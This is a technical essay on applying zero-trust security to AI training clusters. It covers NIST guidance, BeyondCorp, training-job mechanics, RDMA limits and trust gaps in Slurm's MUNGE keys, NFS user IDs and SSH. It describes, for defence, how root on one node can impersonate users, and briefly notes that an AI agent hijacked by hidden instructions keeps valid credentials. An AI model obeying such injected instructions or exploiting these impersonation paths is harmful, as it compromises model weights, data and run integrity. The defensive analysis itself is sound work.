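# Adapting Zero-Trust Architecture to AI Training Clusters

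## What zero trust means and how a training cluster works

Zero trust is a security model for computer networks in which no user, device or program gets access based on its network location alone. The system grants or denies each request based on the requester's identity, the condition of the machine the request comes from, and a policy set by the system's owner. Companies and governments developed the model for office work, in which employees use laptops to open payroll records, email and internal websites. A training cluster, by contrast, consists of many servers, each with several graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by a fast private network so that they can train AI models as one machine. In normal operation, those servers exchange data constantly and trust one another by default.

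### From the perimeter to BeyondCorp

Zero trust was designed to replace the perimeter model, in which a firewall separates a company's network from the internet and any device inside can reach internal services directly. An employee at home connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which in effect puts their laptop inside the firewall. Ward (2014) gave the standard objection in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past the perimeter has fairly easy access to the whole privileged intranet. Security engineers call an attacker's spread from one internal machine to the next "lateral movement".

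Doubts about the perimeter are older than the term "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), the reference text of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to a US Defense Department design called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicized the idea of relying less on network location. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term.

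Google showed that zero trust could work at scale. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes how, by 2011, the company's network perimeter was failing both the staff outside it and the systems inside it. Staff working from homes, hotels and buses had to tunnel in. Contractors in Google's offices were on the privileged network, though they needed only a few internal systems, and people regularly carried compromised laptops into the building. BeyondCorp rests on three principles: the network a person connects from does not determine which services that person can reach; access depends on what Google knows about the user and the device; and the system authenticates, authorizes and encrypts every request.

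Most of the work went into keeping track of devices. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. A program used this inventory to assign each device a trust tier, and each internal resource required a minimum tier. Gateways in front of the resources allowed or refused access based on decisions from a central access control engine. A laptop missing some minor patches dropped to a middle tier and lost access to some applications. One missing a critical patch could reach only the services that would repair it, and a stolen one could reach nothing. A change in a device's state usually took effect at the gateways in less than a second. The gateway for web traffic was a proxy, and Spear, Cittadini and Saltonstall (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe its design.

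Google's first access policy copied the old network-based rules, and engineers tightened it as the inventory improved. Typing errors in the inventory locked people out. Tishbi and colleagues put the time for "most of the basics" at several years, even though Google owned nearly every part of the system.

### The NIST architecture

NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture* in August 2020 as Special Publication (SP) 800-207. It is guidance, which private organizations may follow or ignore; the mandates that bind US agencies are separate documents. At its center stand seven tenets, which in plain words come to this:

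1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it takes place, so a request from the company's own network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. A grant of access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs.
4. Policy is dynamic. A decision takes account of the user, the program and the state of the device, and may also weigh the time, the place and past behavior.
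5. The organization monitors the condition of all the equipment it owns or admits, and trusts none of it by default.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access and continue after it, so that the system can demand fresh proof in the middle of a session.
7. The organization gathers as much information as it can about equipment, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

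Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and accept that a design may not fully meet all of them. The third is less strict than it sounds, because access may be granted based on a check made only "sometime recently".

Two components apply the tenets. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and opens, blocks or ends the connection accordingly. NIST divides the policy decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which puts it into effect.

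Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the personnel database. The enforcement point here consists of an agent, which is a small program on the laptop, and a gateway directly in front of the database. The agent intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine looks up the employee's privileges, compares the laptop's software and patches with the company's records, and checks the database's own requirements and reports of current attacks. Some engines require the request to meet every criterion on a list, while others compute a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, the administrator sends the agent and gateway what they need to find each other, such as an address, a port and a session key. The agent and gateway connect only after receiving this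 information, and then begin exchanging encrypted data.

The exchange that sets up the connection runs on a control plane, which NIST wants to be at least logically separate from the data plane that carries the work. The administrator closes the connection when the task is done, the session times out, the employee fails to authenticate again, or an alarm goes off. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine can catch this only if it keeps a history, because each request is permissible on its own.

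The implicit trust zone is everything behind the enforcement point. NIST compares it to the boarding area of an airport, where passengers and crew move freely after passing a checkpoint and are all trusted to the same degree. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already passed it. The remedy is to shrink the zone by moving enforcement points closer to what they protect. In the laptop example, the zone contains a single database.

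The zone cannot always be this small. Some older systems cannot communicate with a gateway of their own, and for these NIST describes a variant in which one gateway guards the boundary of a whole data center. The guarded area is called an enclave, and the machines inside it trust one another. (Hardware engineers also use "enclave" for protected memory, but here it always means the network area.) In this variant, however, the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and a user admitted for one resource may be able to see others.

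*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST SP 800-207A, covers applications built from many small services that call one another. It adds a short-lived cryptographic identity for each service and a proxy beside each service as the enforcement point. The proxy encrypts connections and checks both the calling service and the user behind the call. Checking the services' identities again at every call would slow the application badly, so services authenticate when they open a connection and keep that connection short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes.

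Zero trust guidance typically describes a person or service that requests a resource and waits for a response. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide developed with 24 collaborators, follows this model. It focuses on a workforce, split between home and office, that needs access to enterprise resources from any device.

### A training job from login to checkpoint

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working training cluster in unusual detail. Upstage used the cluster between August and December 2025 to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, and Lablup supplied the management software. The cluster had 63 servers, or nodes, with eight GPUs each, for a total of 504 GPUs. The training job used 60 nodes, and the other three were spares. The largest clusters are hundreds of times bigger but have the same parts.

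Much as in the laptop example, a job begins when an engineer proves their identity, here by logging in to a login node. The engineer then submits a description of the job that specifies how many nodes it needs, which software to load, and where the data is. After that, the engineer need not be present. The scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, starts programs on the engineer's behalf.

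Lablup's scheduler has to start all 60 nodes together, because a partial set would deadlock while its members tried to establish contact. It therefore either grants all 60 or leaves the whole request in the queue. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a scheduler that also places a large job to suit the layout of the network. The paper notes that working out a new placement after each hardware failure adds too much overhead, and suggests keeping spare nodes close by instead.

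Next, the programs on the nodes connect to one another and form communication groups. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on failure recovery, reports that this can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. In Lablup's cluster, each node then read about 200 gigabytes from shared storage over about 25 minutes. An early attempt at this step took more than eight hours because of a fault that appeared only when 60 nodes sent requests at once. Tests on two to four nodes had not revealed it. A security check that adds no delay on four nodes may likewise slow down a cluster of 60.

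Training is a loop. Upstage ran six groups of ten nodes in parallel, each group holding a complete copy of the model divided among its nodes. Before a group computes a layer, its GPUs collect the missing pieces of that layer from one another. Each of the 480 GPUs then processes its own 28 training sequences, 13,440 in total, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on those sequences. All copies of the model must change identically, so the GPUs average their gradients to get *g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₄₈₀) / 480. In the simplest form of training, each parameter *w* then becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size, and the loop starts again.

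In a collective operation, all the GPUs in a job combine or share data. AllReduce sums gradients, and AllGather collects pieces of the model. This sharing affects security because a wrong gradient from one node changes the weights on all sixty. The groups also reassemble each layer as they go, so even if a node permanently stores only a tenth of the model, the rest passes through its memory.

The traffic runs over the fabric, the high-speed network between nodes, which here provides 3.2 terabits per second for each node. To reach this speed, the network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a fabric at Meta that joins more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings, where a message between buildings has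 30 times the latency of a message within a rack. Lablup's cluster kept three networks physically separate: the fabric, a storage network, and ordinary Ethernet for management.

Since every GPU waits for the average, the job moves at the pace of its slowest node. *FFTrainer* explains that if one node fails, the others wait in the collective operation until a time-out expires. Failures are routine. Lablup recorded 17 in 55 days and cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs.

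Training jobs limit lost work by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of training runs, lists the contents of a checkpoint as the parameters, the internal state of the optimizer (the procedure that applies the gradients) and the seeds of the random number generators. During the main phase of the Solar Open run, the cluster wrote a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, with about 20 gigabytes from each node, or roughly 1.2 terabytes for the job. After a failure, the management software could automatically restart the job from the last checkpoint, and the median interval between automatic attempts was 11 minutes.

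Over the 55 days, the data on shared storage grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. That growth amounts to several hundred successive versions of the model on one file system. Newer designs spread checkpoints across more locations. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints in each node's own memory and in that of its peers, and moves the large ones to remote storage. In Lablup's cluster, storage traffic fell to almost nothing between the long read at the start and the periodic writes, so a large read of old checkpoints in the middle of a run ought to stand out to a defender, at least where no other job shares the storage.

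### Four zones

NIST has published a reference architecture for machines of this kind. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones by function: access, management, computing and storage.

| Zone | What it contains | Who or what reaches it | Typical threats |
|---|---|---|---|
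| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks | Password guessing, hijacked sessions, malicious downloads |
| Management | Scheduler, identity and configuration services, node software images, logs | Administrators, through extra controls; users only indirectly, through the scheduler | Takeover of privileged programs that act for users |
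| Computing | Nodes and fabric | Jobs that the scheduler starts | Leaks between users who share nodes, faulty or abusive programs, memory access that bypasses the operating system |
| Storage | Parallel file systems (spread over many servers for speed), long-term archives | Nodes that mount the file systems; users through the access zone | Theft, deletion or corruption of data |

The map predates the present scale of AI training and covers scientific supercomputers in general, but NIST counts training AI models among the main uses of these machines. NIST also names two adopters: Amazon Web Services, which advises customers to build in a similar way, and Isambard-AI, a British AI supercomputer.

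The zones are less isolated from one another than a table suggests. Most of these file systems rely on the operating system of the node that mounts them to enforce file permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that mounts the file system therefore controls all the data on it and may gain privileges in other zones. They add that, depending on the configuration, someone with root (full administrator) access on one compute node may have it on every system in the cluster. In SP 800-207's terms, such a cluster has an enforcement point at the login node and one implicit trust zone behind it, which contains the model, the data and every GPU.

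### What there is to protect, and from whom

The most valuable thing in the storage zone is usually the model weights, the parameters that training produces. They are stored as files, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the owner may not notice because the originals are still there. During a training run, the weights exist in GPU memory, on the fabric and in checkpoints, so securing the storage zone alone does not protect them.

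Training data is the second asset. It may include personal records or licensed material, and it too leaves the storage zone, since each node keeps a working copy in memory. The third asset is the integrity of the run, meaning assurance that the finished weights come from the code and data the developers chose. An attacker who alters the data, software or gradients may change how the model behaves without stealing anything. A less sophisticated attacker can delay all the nodes by slowing just one.

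Outside thieves have to start in the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to external networks. A stolen password or hijacked session gives them the same access as the legitimate user. How much more they can reach depends on what is behind the login node.

Insiders start with more access than outside attackers, and in a cluster they include more than a company's own staff. Five organizations ran the cluster that Lablup describes, including the cloud operator, the GPU maker and the storage supplier. Administrators are the hardest insiders to guard against because they manage the ordinary access controls. One technical safeguard is the trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to protect memory and processing so that the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read them.

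An attacker who tampers with software does not need to break into the cluster, because the operators install the software themselves. Training code depends on layers of libraries, many of them open source. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining program with 150 dependencies, and observe that security flaws in research software are not routinely published through a formal process. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware of which firmware and software a machine is running. It lets an operator detect a changed component, provided that someone knows what the correct version looks like.

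Zero trust in its usual form handles misbehaving programs worse than any other adversary. A training script may have a bug, and an AI agent that submits jobs or manages files for an engineer may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for supercomputers that host such agents, points out that existing deployments check who is asking and in what context, but a hijacked agent is who it claims to be. Its credentials are valid and its node may have nothing wrong with it, so the policy engine has no reason to refuse its requests unless the policy also describes the task.

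## What zero trust assumes that a training cluster lacks

NIST's definition of zero trust is broad enough to cover a training cluster. The "subjects" in Rose and colleagues include applications and other non-human entities, and the resources include computing services. The mechanism, however, has its roots in organizations with scattered offices and mobile staff. It works smoothly in the laptop example because of six conditions that nobody there needs to state:

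1. The request comes from a person on a managed device.
2. It passes through software that can inspect it.
3. Sessions are short.
4. A refusal harms only the requester.
5. A security agent can run on every endpoint.
6. A decision takes little time compared with the work it admits.

All six more or less hold at a cluster's login node. The engineer connects from a laptop, the login node's operating system handles the connection, and if it refuses the connection, everyone else's jobs keep running. NIST SP 800-223 notes that machines in the access zone work much like enterprise servers, so general security tools suit them. Bulk data transfer is an exception, because many sites put no ordinary firewall in front of their data transfer nodes, where it would slow transfers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of security controls for supercomputers, mentions inspecting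 a copy of the traffic instead. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since published the final version, which adapts 60 standard controls to these machines.

Behind the login node, however, supercomputers typically rely on a trusted domain where programs run at nearly the full speed of the hardware, according to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024). Some of the six assumptions fail there because physics prevents any design from meeting them at the speed that training needs. Others fail because operators built their systems for other goals, although they could have met these assumptions.

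### A person on a managed device

In an office, the policy engine can ask an employee to confirm a login on their phone. In a cluster, there may be nobody to answer a prompt once the engineer has submitted the job. NIST's draft overlay allows for this by requiring more than one proof of identity at the entrance to the cluster, then permitting connections between nodes without a second proof as long as the identity stays the same.

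The engineer can still be identified after the job starts, because the scheduler records whose job runs on which node. *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center* (Newburn, 2023), a set of slides from NVIDIA, proposes using that record to authorize access to stored files. The draft overlay likewise restricts users to the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Giving identities to the jobs and services themselves, which come and go on thousands of nodes, is harder. *Zero Trust in HPC Centers* (Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee, 2025), the outline of a discussion session for supercomputing staff, lists this as an open question.

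Managed devices are easier to provide in a cluster than in an office. A cluster's operator owns every node, installs the software from central images and, as SP 800-223 describes, regularly checks each node's configuration against a central database. Clusters usually lack an identity for each program, but this is a matter of habit, since cloud applications already give their services short-lived identities.

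### Software that can inspect the request

Rose and colleagues expect an organization to observe all its network traffic and to route all business traffic through at least one enforcement point. They note that an organization can still assess encrypted traffic by its addresses, times and other metadata.

On an ordinary connection, the network card passes each arriving packet to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel applies its firewall rules, identifies the receiving program, and copies the data into that program's memory. Security software can attach to any of these steps.

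Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one node write to another's memory without the receiving node's processor or kernel handling the data. A program first registers a region of its memory with the network card and receives a key for that region. It sends the key and the region's address to its partner on another node, whose card can then send requests containing the address, the key and some data. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data straight into memory, as *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) describes. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) concludes that bypassing the operating system also bypasses every security feature and access control in it.

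An RDMA card is a poor substitute for the kernel. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that these cards cannot interpret the content of a message, so the sender has to supply an exact memory address. RDMA traffic also bypasses the usual encryption software, so the card's own hardware has to do any encryption.

Inspecting traffic on the host is impractical because there is too much of it. A server with eight GPUs and a 400-gigabit port for each can receive 400 gigabytes per second, and passing all of it through the server's main processors would sacrifice the speed that RDMA provides. The network card can do some of this work instead. Heer and colleagues built a card from a reprogrammable chip that encrypts traffic and examines packets with a machine-learning model at 100 gigabits per second. That is a quarter of the speed of one such port, but it shows that the card can take over work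 that the kernel no longer does.

Even a tool that could inspect all the traffic would have trouble deciding what to block, because the traffic is mostly long lists of numbers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware fault at Meta that corrupted 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion. Those values jumped by more than ten million, yet faults of this kind took Meta's engineers between several hours and several days to trace, and an attacker could make much smaller changes.

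### Short sessions

An office worker whose session times out loses a minute logging in again. A training job keeps its connections open for as long as it runs, which may be weeks. Systems usually end sessions for inactivity, but a training program may be idle only because it is waiting for another node to finish. The draft overlay warns that ending sessions at such moments leaves jobs hanging, and advises operators never to end them automatically while a job is running.

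A laptop session combines the engineer's connection with the programs the engineer started, but a cluster can separate them. Tools such as GNU Screen and tmux keep programs running after the connection closes. Without them, a time-out at the login node can kill an interactive job, and the user can lose their place in the queue. The engineer's own session can therefore be as short as any in an office. Only the programs need to run for a long time. Their permissions don't have to last as long, but operators habitually grant them once, at the start.

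### A refusal that harms only the requester

If a gateway wrongly denies a laptop access, it delays one person. Rose and colleagues expect such mistakes and describe a "tuning" phase in which administrators adjust the rules after the system denies legitimate requests.

In a synchronous training job, denying access to one node delays the whole job rather than one person. If the policy engine cuts off a node in the middle of a training step, the other GPUs wait until the operation times out, and the whole job restarts from the last checkpoint, just as if the node had broken down. The remaining GPUs cannot average the gradients they have and continue, because communication libraries typically cannot change the list of members while a job is running.

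Small error rates therefore matter far more in a training cluster than in an office. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and its switch fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure in less than half an hour. Mistaken refusals by a security control add up the same way. One lockout per laptop every five years would hardly disrupt an office, but if a control wrongly cuts off each server once in five years, or 43,800 hours, a job on 2,048 servers stops every 43,800 / 2,048 ≈ 21 hours.

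Operators share this concern. Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker interviewed owners of high-performance computing (HPC) systems. A security vendor's blog post, *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing* (Haddock, 2025), summarizes the interviews and lists workload interruptions from false alarms among the main difficulties. The interviews record expectations and do not measure how often false alarms interrupt workloads.

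Correct refusals also disrupt training. BeyondCorp could restrict a laptop with a missing patch until its owner installed the update. Restricting a training node stops the job, and installing the patch may stop it too. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches and firmware updates among the causes of training interruptions.

However, the stall is partly a design choice. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. When a server fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue with less data per step. The returning replica loads a recent state of the model from its peers while they train the next step. It then adds a gradient of zeros to that step's sum and receives the total, which brings its copy of the model up to date. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes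 to 3. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, so the share of time spent on useful training rises from 44% to 80%. The effect on model quality is less certain because the researchers extrapolated it from runs with 256 GPUs.

A cluster that can tolerate losing a replica in this way can also tolerate refusing a node, though this idles thousands of GPUs for a while. Within a replica, refusing one node still stops the others, because each node holds part of the model that the others need.

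### A security agent on every endpoint

A security agent on an employee's laptop uses a little of a processor that is mostly idle. Cluster operators have less spare capacity because they devote almost all their resources to computation. NIST notes in SP 800-223 that many enterprise security tools are designed for stand-alone devices and may not work well on a supercomputer. Malware scanners made for a single machine are too slow for petabytes of storage. Some tools stop working when a node's storage is on another machine. Installing forensic software on every node would be unreasonable.

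Synchronous training can also magnify an agent's overhead, because a pause on one node can delay the others. An agent that pauses its node for a tenth of a second once an hour, at a random moment, wastes 0.003% of that machine's time. Across 2,048 nodes, about 11 such pauses would fall within a training step of 20 seconds, the average that Salpekar and colleagues report. If a pause on one node delays the rest, the job loses at least 0.5% of every step, and nearly 6% if the delays add up. An agent that makes a node permanently slower may be worse still. *MCCL* notes that slow hardware is harder to detect than dead hardware, and that its effect persists over thousands of steps.

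Still, training clusters fail to meet this assumption mainly because of habit. Meta already collects data from every GPU in a job, every 5 to 20 seconds, to find the server responsible for a hang. Salpekar and colleagues report that the collection has no effect on training speed and uses less than a megabyte of ordinary memory per GPU. In a test with about 1,500 injected failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. It looks for faults rather than intruders, but it shows that an agent on every node can add little overhead when engineers design it for a cluster.

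### What counts as an access request

How long an access decision takes relative to the work it admits depends on what the system treats as one request. The NIST definition refers to "per-request access decisions", while the third tenet grants access per session. In an office the difference is small, because opening a database is both a request and the start of a session. In a cluster, the unit could be a packet, a message, a connection or a job, and the choice changes the number of decisions by many orders of magnitude. Indiviglio and colleagues list as an open question how a center could authorize each request in a Message Passing Interface (MPI) job without an unacceptable loss of speed. MPI is a standard way for programs on a supercomputer to exchange data.

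The training run for Meta's Llama 3 405B offers realistic numbers for an example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a job on 16,384 GPUs, eight to a server, with links of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The example also assumes that a policy engine takes one millisecond per decision.

Physical limits make it unworkable to consult a policy engine about every packet. A port that sends 4-kibibyte packets at full speed emits 400 × 10⁹ / (8 × 4,096) ≈ 12.2 million packets per second, ignoring headers, and all the ports together emit about 200 billion. Each port sends a new packet every 82 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 16 meters through optical fiber, so an answer from a policy engine more than 8 meters away could not arrive before the next packet was due. Holding packets for the millisecond a decision takes would require 50 megabytes of buffer per port, and the engine would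 have to work on 200 million decisions at once. The wait would also add a millisecond to a network delay that is otherwise tens of microseconds at most.

One RDMA message can span many packets. If messages average one mebibyte, each port sends about 48,000 per second, or one every 21 microseconds. The whole cluster would still need almost 800 million decisions per second, and each decision would take nearly 50 times as long as sending the message.

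A pair of GPUs can keep using the same connection, so connections are fewer. 16,384 GPUs form 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 ≈ 134 million possible pairs, and a single engine that took about 1 millisecond to decide whether to allow each pair's connection, one after another, would need 37 hours. But most pairs never communicate. In Meta's main configuration, each GPU belongs to a group of 8, a group of 16 that divides the model's layers, and a group of 128 that combines gradients. The group of 8 is normally within one server, so each GPU has at most 15 + 127 = 142 partners over the fabric. That makes about 1.2 million pairs, less than 1% of those possible.

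One engine would still need 19 minutes to check these connections. If every server instead checks its own GPUs' partners against a list that the scheduler issued beforehand, each server makes 8 × 142 = 1,136 checks, which take 1.1 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues report that setting up connections among about 16,000 GPUs already takes 17 seconds. Deciding per connection is therefore practical if the servers decide locally and only for pairs that the job uses.

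Finally, a job launch recurs after every failure. *TrainMover* gives the mean time between failures for the Llama 3 run as 2.7 hours, which means about nine launches a day. Checking the user, the software and all 2,048 servers in parallel could take ten seconds, 10,000 times as long as the assumed decision time, and still use only 0.1% of the time between failures. At 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes, the same check would use 0.9%.

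| Unit of access | Number in the example | Time available | Is a decision on each one affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet (4 KiB) | 200 billion per second | 82 nanoseconds per port | No |
| Message (assumed 1 MiB) | 800 million per second | 21 microseconds per port | No |
| Connection | 134 million possible pairs, about 1.2 million in use | Seconds, at each start | Yes, if each server decides for itself |
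| Job | 1 launch, repeated about nine times a day | Seconds to minutes | Yes |

These limits apply to decisions, but enforcement can be much more frequent. An RDMA card already checks a key on every incoming request. It can do this at full speed because it only compares the key with a stored value, without checking who the requester is or whether the node has changed since the key was issued. A policy engine could make one careful decision when a connection opens, and the card could then apply it to the millions of packets that follow. This protection depends on the key being secret, and *A Double-Edged Sword* found that such keys are not.

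Applying each access decision to a larger unit requires fewer decisions but puts more inside the implicit trust zone. With one decision per job, all 16,384 GPUs trust one another until the job ends. The draft overlay allows this by classifying connections between a job's own programs as authorized internal connections. With one decision per connection, a hijacked node cannot reach GPUs outside its groups or in other users' jobs. It can still send a false gradient to its legitimate partners, since they must accept its data for training to continue.

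## Trust built into cluster software

Even if a policy confined a hijacked node to its partners in one job, the software on most clusters would give it a much wider reach. Schedulers, file systems and communication libraries accept information from other machines without verifying it. Some of these designs save time. *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata et al., 2023) summarizes a talk by Ryan Adamson of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, who argued that speed comes first in supercomputing and security is often an afterthought. Other designs assume that one team administers every computer in the machine room, so information from any machine can be trusted as if it came from that team. An attacker with root on a single node breaks that assumption, and how much this puts at risk depends on the software layer.

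### The scheduler's shared key

Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters, consists of a central controller and a background program on every node. Before accepting a job, the controller must verify the sender's user ID (UID) and group ID (GID), the numbers Unix systems use to identify users and groups.

Most Slurm installations get this proof from MUNGE, a small authentication service. MUNGE's overview explains that an earlier method forwarded the user's identity over connections that only root could open. Each machine had a limited supply of these connections, and the receiving machine could not tell whether the identity was authentic. MUNGE solved both problems with a secret key that every machine in the cluster holds. It works as follows:

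1. The engineer's submission program asks the MUNGE service on the login node for a credential.
2. The service learns the program's UID and GID from the local operating system.
3. It writes a message with these numbers, the time, a lifetime and any extra data, and uses the shared key to encrypt the message and to compute a short authentication code.
4. The program sends the resulting credential to the controller along with the job.
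5. The MUNGE service on the controller's machine decrypts the credential, recomputes the code and compares the two. It also checks that the credential has not expired and that nobody has already used it on that machine.
6. If everything matches, the service reports the UID and GID, and the controller decides what that user may do.

The sender computes *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*), where *m* is the message and *K* is the key. The receiver also computes MAC(*K*, *m*) and accepts the message if the result equals *t*. Nobody can alter the UID undetected without *K*. But both sides use the same *K*, so every machine that can check a credential can also create one. Digital signatures avoid this because the signer uses a private key and the receiver needs only the matching public key.

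Slurm's official documentation, *Authentication Plugins*, tells administrators to make the key file readable only by MUNGE's own account. Root on a node can still read it and then produce a valid code for any UID, including those of the cluster's administrators. Root can also get a valid code without reading the file, by running a program under any UID on its own node, because the local MUNGE service will correctly certify that UID. Giving each node a separate key would therefore not be enough. The controller would also have to limit which UIDs it accepts from each node.

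An attacker who can impersonate any user can cancel that user's jobs or submit new ones, which then run on other nodes with the user's access to data and checkpoints. Common ways of ranking security flaws can miss this. *Pragmatic Security Audits* (Walker, Dessouky and Stradling, 2025) describes a scoring method from a supercomputer deployment. Its illustrative impact scores are 4 out of 10 for a flaw on a compute node and 9 for a flaw in the system management interface. On a cluster with a shared scheduler key, a flaw that gives an attacker root on a compute node deserves a score close to 9.

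In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw in versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. An attacker with local access to a machine, but without root, could extract key material and impersonate any user (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). A security audit had found the flaw, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that used it. EGI (2026), a federation of European computing centers, rated the risk critical, partly because a working demonstration existed.

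Installing the corrected version was easy, and several administrators reported doing so without interrupting jobs. Replacing the key was harder. Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, wrote in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* that no mechanism existed for replacing it safely on a running cluster, and advised against doing so if a site patched promptly. Dunlap told sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys, which is safer because a copied key remains valid until someone replaces it. Replacing the key is also less disruptive on a training cluster than on a shared supercomputer with hundreds of unrelated jobs, because the operator can save a checkpoint, change the key and restart one job. In Lablup's cluster, restarting a job meant about 25 minutes of reading from storage.

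Slurm has had its own alternative to MUNGE since version 23.11. The February flaw did not affect this alternative, and since version 24.05 it can hold several keys at once, each with an optional expiry date, so administrators can replace keys without restarting the whole cluster. However, all hosts still share a key, and the only algorithm supported is symmetric, meaning the same secret is used to create and check credentials. Canonical's *Cryptography and authentication* describes a packaged cluster system that uses this option, with one key on all Slurm nodes. To switch from MUNGE, administrators must first drain the cluster of running jobs, according to Slurm's newer documentation.

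Slurm also accepts signed web tokens, though only from client programs that contact its servers. Canonical's system signs them with RSA, which allows a private key to sign tokens and a separate public key to check them, but Canonical's documentation describes sharing the private key for checking. This removes the benefit of separate keys, because any machine that holds the private key to check tokens can also create them.

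Kubernetes, a container scheduler that many companies use for AI jobs, gives each node less authority. Each node has its own certificate, and the Node authorizer lets the node read secrets and configuration only for programs scheduled on it. Someone with root access to a node can still misuse those programs' credentials, but cannot use the node's certificate to impersonate other nodes or users.

### User numbers and shared files

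The usual form of NFS (Network File System), the standard Unix protocol for shared files, lacks even a shared key. When a program opens a file, its node's kernel sends the server a request that includes the user's numeric ID and group IDs. The server compares these IDs with the file's permissions but cannot verify that the IDs are genuine. Lustre, a parallel file system common on large clusters, also relies on the IDs the client sends unless administrators configure stronger authentication.

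This arrangement made sense when the same people ran the file server and all its clients. It also suits batch jobs, which can read and write for weeks without a password. But root on a node can send any UID. Many NFS servers reduce requests from UID 0 (root) to the privileges of an anonymous user. This "root squashing" protects files that belong to root, but root on the node can still act under the UID of the engineer who owns the checkpoints.

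Kerberos, an authentication system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replaces the bare number with proof of identity. The user logs in to a central server and receives a time-limited credential called a ticket. The node then uses the ticket to obtain a session key for the file server, and each file request carries a code computed with that key. NFS offers three levels of Kerberos protection: one authenticates the requests, another also detects changes to the data, and the strictest encrypts everything. Lustre supports similar levels.

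Root on a node can still use the tickets of users whose jobs are running there, but not the tickets of users who have never sent one to that node. This protection requires the scheduler to forward tickets to every node and keep renewing them, since tickets typically last hours and training jobs last weeks. Encrypting the data also takes processor time on both sides, which matters most when all the nodes read their data at once.

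Other measures check the machine rather than the user. NFS can run over TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and servers can require a certificate from each client. This keeps out the rogue machine NIST warns about, but an admitted node can still report any UID. Lustre can authenticate groups of nodes with shared keys, translate or restrict the UIDs they send, and limit each group to one directory. This coarser control fits training clusters well, because a large job usually doesn't share its nodes. If those nodes can mount only the job's directory, they can't use false UIDs to open anyone else's files.

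Some clusters keep checkpoints in object storage, which programs reach through web requests instead of mounting a file system. In the widely copied design of Amazon's S3, each request carries a signature made with the requester's secret key, and the service checks the request against that requester's permissions. Operators can give each job temporary credentials limited to its own data. The method is mature, but training programs that expect an ordinary file system may need changes to use it.

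### SSH between nodes

SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual tool for logging in to another machine. Early parallel programs used it to start a process on each node, so administrators made logins between nodes automatic to avoid entering a password for each one. With host-based authentication, the connecting node signs a request with its own key and names the user. The receiving node accepts that name if the signature matches a host key it already has on file. Anyone with root access on the connecting node can use its key to log in to the receiving node as any ordinary user.

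Many sites instead let each user keep a private key, without a passphrase, in a home directory that all nodes share. Hosts then no longer have to trust each other, but the risk moves to the file system. If the file server accepts false user IDs, root on one node can read those keys and use them to log in elsewhere.

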